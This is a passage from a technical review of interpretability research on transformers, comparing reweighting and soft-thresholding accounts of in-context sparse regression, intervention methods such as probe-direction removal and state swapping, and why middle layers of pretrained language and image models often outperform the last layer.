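Attention computes the expression in brackets, and the MLP applies the threshold. *Covariance-Aware Transformers for Quadratic Programming and Decision Making* (2026) gives a similar construction, in which the MLP needs only two hidden units per weight.

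As shown earlier, gradient descent on reweighted features is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of ηr̂ⱼ² for feature j. The prompt's labels determine these step sizes at the start, and they then stay fixed. Soft-thresholding instead applies the same rule to the features in every prompt and selects among them again after each step.

The example from the section on reweighting shows the difference. The true weights are (2, 0), and the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have labels 2, 2 and −2. In the table, soft-thresholding uses ordinary gradient steps of size 1 and thresholds of 2/3, 2/9 and 2/27, which suit this prompt, and reweighting uses η = 1/4, as before.

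| Steps | Reweighting | Soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.00, −0.07) | (1.33, 0) |
| 2 | (1.98, −0.07) | (1.78, 0) |
| 3 | (1.98, −0.06) | (1.93, 0) |

Reweighting starts much closer to the answer, but its error then shrinks by only about 10% per step. Soft-thresholding immediately removes the irrelevant feature but shrinks the relevant weight too far. Its error then falls by two thirds with each step.

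Liu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks geometrically in general. For noiseless labels, bounded inputs and enough examples, suitable parameters exist such that, with high probability, the distance from the true weights after K layers is at most

b e^{−αK},

where b bounds the sum of the absolute weights and α does not depend on K. Each further layer therefore reduces the bound by the same factor. "Enough" means at least 8(4s − 2)²(log d + log s − log δ)/c examples, where s is the number of relevant features, d the number of all features, δ the permitted probability of failure and c an unspecified constant.

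In their experiments, d = 20 and s = 3, so the proof requires about 5,100/c examples for δ = 0.1. The prompts contain only ten, so they probably fall outside the proof, as with the theorem of Chen and colleagues. Two trained 12-layer transformers did better than 12 steps of the soft-thresholding algorithm with trained parameters, so they solve the task well. But the experiments compare only prediction errors, which don't show what method the transformers use.

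### What the existing evidence can and cannot separate

Most of the evidence for reweighting fits soft-thresholding too, at least with small changes to the construction:

| Observation | Reweighting | Soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk than least squares on short sparse prompts | Expected | Expected |
| Label more decodable with depth | Expected | Expected if the hidden state holds a running prediction |
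| Lower risk in the preprocessing probe | Expected | Expected if the hidden state holds a running prediction |
| Many heads matter in layer 1 and one in later layers | Expected | Possible, but not predicted |
| Extra heads help only when few features matter | Expected | Not explained |

The condition about a running prediction matters because the construction of Liu and colleagues stores the estimated weights next to the query's raw input and can multiply the two at the end. These weights are the same for every query in a prompt, so they would not help the new learner in the preprocessing probe. A version that also stored a prediction for each query after every layer would lower the probe's risk.

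The head pattern is weak evidence either way. Taken literally, the construction of Liu and colleagues has four heads in every layer, which does not match the head-masking results. But it uses ReLU attention, where two heads can replace one linear head because max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a. A softmax model could therefore need a different number of heads, and its first layer might also need several for other purposes. The dependence on sparsity favours reweighting more clearly, since the soft-thresholding account does not explain why extra heads would be especially useful when few features matter.

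Three predictions differ enough to test:

- **The example tokens after layer 1.** Reweighting changes the features of every example. Soft-thresholding leaves them as they were and changes only the estimated weights.
- **The later MLPs.** In the reweighting account, these have no essential role. One could replace each of them with its best linear approximation, which should cost little. Under soft-thresholding, it would remove the model's advantage on sparse prompts.
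- **Exact zeros.** One can measure how much the prediction changes when one feature of the query changes slightly. Under soft-thresholding, many irrelevant features should have no effect at all. Under reweighting, they should have small effects of varying size.

### Why a construction shows only what is possible

Both accounts rest on theorems of the form "there exists a set of parameters". Training reduces the prediction error rather than searching for an algorithm that a person has written down, and any two sets of parameters that make the same predictions have the same error.

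Kantamneni and colleagues give a simple case. If y = wx without noise, one example (x₁, y₁) is enough to predict the label for x₂, either as (y₁/x₁)x₂ or as (x₂/x₁)y₁. Both calculations give the same answer, but only the first computes the weight w = y₁/x₁. A transformer could therefore solve the task perfectly without representing w.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) acknowledges that different attention parameters can express the same solution, so it looks for its construction in a trained model. But that model's training target is the least-squares estimate instead of the label, which makes a least-squares mechanism more likely than in the models of Chen and colleagues.

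The answer may also vary from model to model. Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm best matching their transformers' predictions changed with model size and the noise in the data. A one-head model trained on noiseless labels could well select features differently from an eight-head model trained on noisy ones.

Interventions can rule out some explanations of how a model works but may not leave only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks on simple Boolean functions so that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several algorithms passed the same causal tests on one network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. An intervention is therefore most useful when the rival explanations predict different results.

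### Removing a decoded direction

An intervention sets part of a hidden state to a chosen value and then runs the remaining layers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines the same operation for a hypothesised algorithm, so that researchers can change the corresponding quantity in the network and the algorithm and compare the outputs. In its small example, raising one hidden value from −0.34 to 1.34 changes a network's output from −1.2 (false) to 0.48 (true). Setting a variable to true in the matching Boolean program also changes that program's output from false to true.

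The simplest intervention is to delete the directions a probe uses. To test first-layer reweighting, one would fit probes for the 16 products r̂ⱼxⱼ at the query and remove the directions they use. But this would also delete their sum, which is already an estimate of the label. One can instead remove only the differences between the products and check with another probe that the sum is still decodable. If the later layers learn from reweighted features, the excess risk should then rise sharply, because the sum alone misses at least 59% of the signal at the training length. If the risk hardly changes once the separate products are gone, that counts against reweighting.

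Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show how a successful probe can mislead. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Linear probes could decode how deeply nested each position was (with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder tasks), but removing the direction the probes used did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

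When Sharma and colleagues changed the attention layer's queries and keys, they found that the decoded directions help determine where the model attends, even though the results so far suggest that the model does not use them. The model probably had enough other information to find the right bracket without them. A second copy of the reweighted features could hide their importance in the same way.

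Harm from removing a direction also doesn't establish that the model uses the probed quantity, because any direction may carry other information the model needs. For the distance between brackets, removing random directions did much more harm than removing the same number of directions identified by the probe. The effects of removing different components can also cancel. Tiwari and colleagues changed 31% of answers by removing 96 shared components, but only 10% by removing all 126.

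### Swapping states between prompts

Replacing a state with one from another prompt avoids deleting anything. For first-layer reweighting, one can choose two prompts, A and B, with the same inputs and the same query but different relevant features, say 1 to 4 in A and 5 to 8 in B. Only the labels of the examples then differ. One runs both prompts through layer 1, puts B's hidden state for the query into A, and lets the later layers finish. With many noiseless examples, the accounts predict three different answers:

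| What the first layer gives the query | Prediction after the swap |
|---|---|
| Reweighted features | Close to 0 |
| A first estimate of the label | Close to B's answer |
| A first estimate of the weights, for soft-thresholding | Close to A's answer |

Reweighting emphasises features 5 to 8 in the query and almost erases features 1 to 4. The later layers learn from A's examples that features 1 to 4 matter, but little of those features remains in the query. If the first layer instead stores an accurate estimate of the label, the later layers have few errors left to correct in A's examples, and B's estimate remains. With soft-thresholding, the query contains B's weights and its own unchanged features, and every later layer uses A's examples to correct the weights.

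An answer close to A's or B's would therefore count against reweighting. At the training length of 12 examples, the correlations are rough and the three predictions overlap, so researchers would need to run each algorithm on the same swaps and see which best matches the transformer. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for language models that predict sequences generated by hidden Markov models. For each of nine candidate predictors, it fits a probe, swaps the eight-dimensional part of the hidden state that the probe reads, and measures how well the model's new output agrees with that candidate.

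The effect of a swap depends on which layer it follows. In a two-layer model in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), swapping the hidden states of an explanation after the first layer redirected the model's conclusion in 73–89% of cases for most training methods. The same swap after the second layer never did, because no attention layer remained to carry the new information to the token that gives the conclusion. At the query itself, by contrast, a swap after the last layer always transfers the answer, whatever algorithm produced it.

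Successfully swapping a whole state also does not show which part of it mattered. Huang and Chang changed the model's count by swapping object states, but they could not decode an accurate count from those states with probes.

### Replacing a layer's output with the hypothesised quantity

A more demanding test is to replace the layer's output with a reconstruction that uses only the quantities in the hypothesis. One fits a linear map from these quantities to the real hidden states, applies it to new prompts, and passes the result to the later layers. One should not train the map on the final answer, for the reason given with the pasting experiment.

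A test of reweighting would compare three versions of layer 1's output. The first is built from the raw inputs and labels only, the second also includes the products r̂ⱼxⱼ, and the third replaces the products with the weights after one soft-thresholding step. If the hypothesis is right, only the second version should restore most of the original performance. If the raw inputs and labels were enough, the later layers would not need reweighting from layer 1. One could then calculate the products with correlations from a different prompt and check whether the prediction changes in the way the algorithm implies.

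Kantamneni and colleagues tried this kind of replacement on the one-feature task y = wx. They trained 25 transformers with one to five layers, fitted maps from w and w² to their hidden states, and inserted the states for w = 0.5 into every prompt. Four models then behaved as if w were 0.5, five did so partly, and 16 did not. In models that mainly encoded w², some outputs corresponded to w = −0.5, because squaring loses the sign.

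The models in the 16 failures may still use w, because the rebuilt states lack everything that w and w² cannot predict, and the later layers may need some of it. A test of reweighting could fail for the same reason if layer 1 also stores, for example, how many examples the prompt contains. Adding such quantities to the map would help, but with enough of them the map could rebuild almost any state, and success would then be weak evidence of reweighting.

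Successful decoding can mislead when rival quantities are correlated. On the spring task, decoding alone supported all three methods, so Kantamneni and colleagues also rebuilt the models' states from each method's quantity. States rebuilt from e^{AΔt}, the exact method's quantity, gave errors about ten times lower than states rebuilt from the others, and in 18 of the 25 models they did better than always predicting the mean. This is good evidence for the exact method, but Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that the models combine it with others, and their evidence was much weaker for springs with friction.

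### States outside the normal range

All of these interventions can create hidden states that the model never produces by itself, and its response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single entries between states will do this for almost any set of natural states. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius r around the origin, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle.

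Unusual states can even produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues describe a small network that outputs class A when at least one of three ReLU units is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. They then take a state from class B and add the average difference between the classes:

(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).

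The network now outputs class A, as a researcher would hope. But the first two units remain inactive, and the answer comes entirely from the third unit, which has no role in normal operation. In a second example, the same change is harmless in some contexts and switches the answer to a third class in others.

An unusual state has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights map the direction in which it differs to zero. To check whether the difference matters, researchers can measure how far the changed states lie from natural ones, see whether they activate units that natural states rarely activate, and repeat the test in many contexts. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps changed states close to natural ones with the same intended content. In a synthetic test, this reduced their distance measure from 0.032 to 0.007 while the interventions remained more than 99% accurate.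 They caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

Synthetic regression offers another safeguard because researchers can generate a prompt for almost any combination of inputs and correlations. To give the later layers a query with different reweighting, they can change the labels of all the examples, record the query's hidden state after layer 1, and insert it into the original prompt's run. Each state is natural by itself, but its combination with another prompt's examples is still unusual. Researchers can control for this by swapping states between two prompts that have the same weights but different examples. If the prediction stays accurate after that swap, combining prompts cannot explain a large change when the weights differ.

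## Early and middle layers of large pretrained models

Ordinary text and photographs have no known intermediate quantity to probe for, so most studies of large pretrained models train a new classifier on each layer's hidden states and compare how well the classifiers work. Middle layers often do better than the last one. This is consistent with a preparation phase ending in the middle layers, but it doesn't show that one does, because a classifier can succeed at a layer where the computation doesn't happen, and these studies rarely change anything inside the model. Research on how language models pick up a task from examples and how they join pieces of words provides better evidence.

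### How much better the middle layers are

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, such as classifying and clustering texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token, BERT, which fills in missing words using the context on both sides, and Mamba, which has no attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

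Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers balance keeping useful information with discarding noise. They measured how widely the token vectors of a prompt spread over different directions. In Pythia this spread dips in the middle layers, which they attribute to training on next-token prediction. The dip can't be the whole explanation, because BERT shows little of it, yet they report the same advantage for intermediate layers in every architecture they tested. They also found a strong correlation between task scores and measures such as this spread across the layers of one Pythia model. This does not establish a cause, because any two curves that bend in the middle of a network tend to correlate.

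Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues found a smaller advantage in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which tested nine newer language models on 24 text classification tasks. They averaged the token vectors of each text and fitted a logistic regression. Probing the hidden state at 60% of the network's depth instead of after the last layer raised accuracy by about 0.5 points on average, with changes ranging from −1.1 to +1.3 points across models.

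Odonnat and colleagues gained much more, 2.4 points on average, by probing the hidden states at the same depth after the normalisation step that precedes the MLP. This step rescales each token's hidden state but adds no information to it. Rescaling may help because tokens with very long vectors no longer dominate the average over the text. If so, most of the gain reflects how easily the classifier can use the hidden states, and is little evidence of what the model has computed by that layer. They say they want to find useful features for new tasks, not to reverse-engineer the model's computations.

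### Why the last layer falls behind

Training optimizes a language model's last hidden state only for predicting the next token. Later layers may therefore overwrite other information, as the regression models of Guo and colleagues seem to do with Φ(x). If a middle layer represents whether a film review is positive, a new sentiment classifier could work best on that layer even if no later layer uses that information.

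But the best method for the regression task requires Φ(x), while the benchmark tasks have no such connection to what the language model is doing. The layer comparisons also don't include an intervention to test whether later layers use the information.

Image models give some evidence about what makes the last layer worse. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to the last layer in four image transformers and peaked in the middle only in AIM, which is autoregressive, meaning it predicts an image piece by piece. They concluded that autoregressive training is the main cause. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, object that this test used only ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They probed an image transformer with 86 million parameters, trained to classify ImageNet pictures, on 11 other benchmarks. Although this model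 is not autoregressive, its later layers did worse than its middle layers on data that differed more from the training images. After they fine-tuned the whole model on each benchmark, the last layers were the best again.

They take this as evidence that the shift between training and test data is the main cause. The fine-tuning result does show that depth itself isn't the cause, since the architecture was the same. But fine-tuning both exposes the model to the new images and trains its last layer to separate exactly the classes that the probe will test. Specialisation for the training objective would therefore explain the result just as well. For a model trained without labels, one could separate the two explanations by continuing the original training on the new images and then probing again.

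The study also has no independent measure of the shift, and orders the datasets by the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. The larger study by Odonnat and colleagues measures difficulty by the average error of a last-layer probe, and finds a rank correlation of 0.87 between this error and the gain from probing the best location. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a last-layer probe that is already 99.6% accurate can gain at most 0.4 percentage points.

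Their experiment with corrupted images is more convincing. They trained probes on normal images from CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with noise, blur or other damage, varying only the severity of the damage while keeping the transformer and classes the same. The best layer was earlier when the damage was more severe. A shift in the data can therefore favour earlier layers without any change in the objective, although the results depend on how well a probe copes with unfamiliar images as well as on what each layer represents.

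The same study weakens the case for autoregressive training as the main cause in vision. In the 307-million-parameter versions, choosing the best location improved accuracy by an average of 4.4 points in a supervised image transformer but only 1.8 points in AIMv2, an autoregressive model. AIMv2 was trained on more data, which may explain part of the difference.

### The best place inside a layer, and combinations of layers

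Both studies by Odonnat and colleagues also probed inside the layers. For the 86-million-parameter model, the table gives the best accuracy over all layers, in percent, for the layer's output and for the activations between the MLP's two matrices:

| Test images | Layer output | MLP activations |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| Cifar10 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| Cifar10 with speckle noise | 59.8 | 63.4 |
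| Sketches | 33.0 | 34.9 |

The activations were the best place to probe on seven of the 11 benchmarks, mostly the harder ones. They also have four times as many dimensions as the layer's output, which Odonnat and colleagues suggest may help to separate features. Random nonlinear features can have the same effect, as an earlier section explained, so a good control would be to pass the layer's output through a random matrix and the same nonlinearity, then probe the result.

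In the larger study of 15 image models and 18 datasets, the activations were the best place to probe in 65% of cases. The best location was most often in the last layer. Much of the information that an ordinary last-layer probe misses is therefore still available one step earlier, inside that layer, and need not come from an early phase.

Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, combine the layers of an image transformer instead of choosing one. They take two vectors from every layer, the CLS token and the average of the image patches. A small attention module learns how much weight to give each vector, and a linear classifier uses the weighted result. On nine models and 20 datasets, this beat a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token by an average of 5.54 points. The gain was 27 points for reading house numbers, but only 0.04 for STL-10, a set of everyday objects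 that the last-layer probe already classified with 99% accuracy.

Some of this gain comes from the better probe. On average over the datasets, the same attention module gains 1.8 points with only the last layer's two vectors, so the other layers add about 3.7. But an attention module that uses all the last layer's tokens gains 5.3 points, almost as much as the combination of all layers, though less consistently. On house numbers it does better, gaining 30 points. The relevant information was often still in the last layer's patch tokens, but the usual probe missed it because it used only CLS.

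The learned weights favour late layers for familiar kinds of pictures and shift towards middle layers for satellite images and facial expressions. These weights show what the new module uses, but not what the transformer's own later layers use, because nothing inside the transformer changed.

### Compressing a task, then applying it

In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, a setting closer to the regression experiments. A typical prompt contains 15 examples such as "a → b", followed by a query and an arrow, and the model has to continue with the right letter. Five of the tasks use letters, such as copying, capitalising or giving the next letter, and five use lists, such as returning the first item. The letter tasks share the same query, so the model can identify the task only from the examples.

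For each task, Jiang and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the final arrow in 100 prompts. If h̄ₜ is the average state for task t and varₜ the average squared distance from it, their measure, task-distance normalised variance (TDNV), adds up the following ratio over all pairs of different tasks t and u:

(varₜ + varᵤ) / (2‖h̄ₜ − h̄ᵤ‖²).

A low value means that prompts for the same task have similar states and prompts for different tasks have different ones. Suppose the states are single numbers, 1 and 3 for one task and 7 and 9 for another. Each variance is 1 and the averages are 6 apart, so the ratio is 2/72, or about 0.03. If the states were 0 and 4 for the first task and 6 and 10 for the second, the ratio would be about 0.11.

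TDNV first fell and then rose with depth in four families of transformers and in Mamba. Jiang and colleagues call the fall compression, in which the model extracts the task from the examples, and the rise expansion, in which it applies the task to the query. The curve was flat in a model with random parameters, and the U-shape emerged during training. The U-shape disappeared when all the examples had wrong answers. With up to 40% wrong answers, the lowest TDNV stayed below 1 and accuracy fell only slightly. Jiang and colleagues interpret 1 as the point where the variance within tasks equals the squared distance between tasks, which makes sense only if TDNV is an average over pairs and not the sum in their formula.

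The measure alone would be weak evidence of two phases. It can rise in later layers because the states for one task spread out or because the averages for different tasks move closer together. It also falls at a rate of about 1/K with the number of examples K, as one would expect for any average of K independent terms. Jiang and colleagues prove this rate for a single linear attention layer that computes such an average.

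However, they also changed the model's hidden states. They ran a prompt with examples and a dummy query, stored the state at the final arrow after a given layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a real query without examples. The model could then often perform the task, and this worked best at about the layer with the lowest TDNV. Applying the model's final output matrix directly to the hidden state gave poor answers up to that layer and rapidly improving answers from there on.

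This supports the view that earlier layers collect information about the task and later layers can apply it to a new query. The insertion should fail at early layers if the task information hasn't yet reached the arrow, and at late layers if the state already contains the answer to the dummy query. The poor early answers are less informative, because the answer could be present in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

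The experiment doesn't show how the earlier layers identify the task. Capitalising letters is a familiar task, so the model may recognise it without learning anything new from the examples, as Gibson and colleagues' memorising models did with a Markov chain. A task that pairs letters arbitrarily would be a harder test, because the inserted state would have to carry the whole list of pairs. The results also don't show that early layers convert the examples into better training data. In the regression account, the later layers do the learning, whereas here much of it seems to be over by the middle of the network.

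### Joining pieces of words

Language models often receive a word in several pieces and have to combine them, which researchers call detokenization. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the idea goes back to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which had entered the model as "Libert" and "arian". In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed detokenization as the first of four stages of processing. The models they tested kept 72–95% of their accuracy when the researchers deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, which suggests that the boundaries between any such stages are gradual.

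Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the hidden state of a word's last token comes to represent the whole word. They took this state from Llama 2 7B and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For about 23% of the words, it failed with states from every layer.

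They also split words such as "eating" into two pieces and deleted the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word. The share of words they could recover from the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular because they used the same method to choose the outputs and to measure the damage. A second test avoids this problem and shows that later computation depends on the joined word. When the model had to name the capital of a country whose name they had split, deleting the matching outputs lowered accuracy from 88% to 41%, while random deletions lowered it to 74%.

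Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split them in two. They then measured, near the end of the network, how similar the hidden state at the second piece was to that of the unsplit word. In the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the split and unsplit versions led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the fifth with the lowest.

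To separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of words that share a piece. "Poor" and "error" can both end in the piece "or", so any difference at that piece must come from the one before it. They took the output of the second layer's attention at "or" in "poor" and inserted it while the model processed "error". The final state moved towards "poor", closing 53% of the gap on average over such pairs. Most of the effect came from three heads. In a modified comparison, the same swap closed 51% of the gap when the pieces formed a single word, but only 6% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

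"Folder" and "food" can share their first piece, "fo". For such pairs, swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the second layer's MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the current one. The second swap may overstate the MLP's role in combining the pieces, because the MLP's output can also pass on which second piece the word had. But setting this output to zero reduced the similarity for successfully joined words from 0.95 to 0.78, a larger drop than zeroing any other layer's MLP output caused.

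This is the nearest counterpart in text to the preprocessing in small transformers. Attention first copies information from the previous token, and an MLP then encodes the pair nonlinearly, as in the Markov chain models that memorised. The operation is useful for almost any task, like a fixed feature map. It can also happen in stages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word before the whole.

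Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all 12 models they tested, but at different depths. Models that use rotary encoding, which gives attention relative positions, needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative positions let an attention head find the previous token directly, though they have not tested this. Their method compares each split word with an unsplit version, so it leaves out rare words, technical terms and many names, which are always split. Joining probably matters most for these words.
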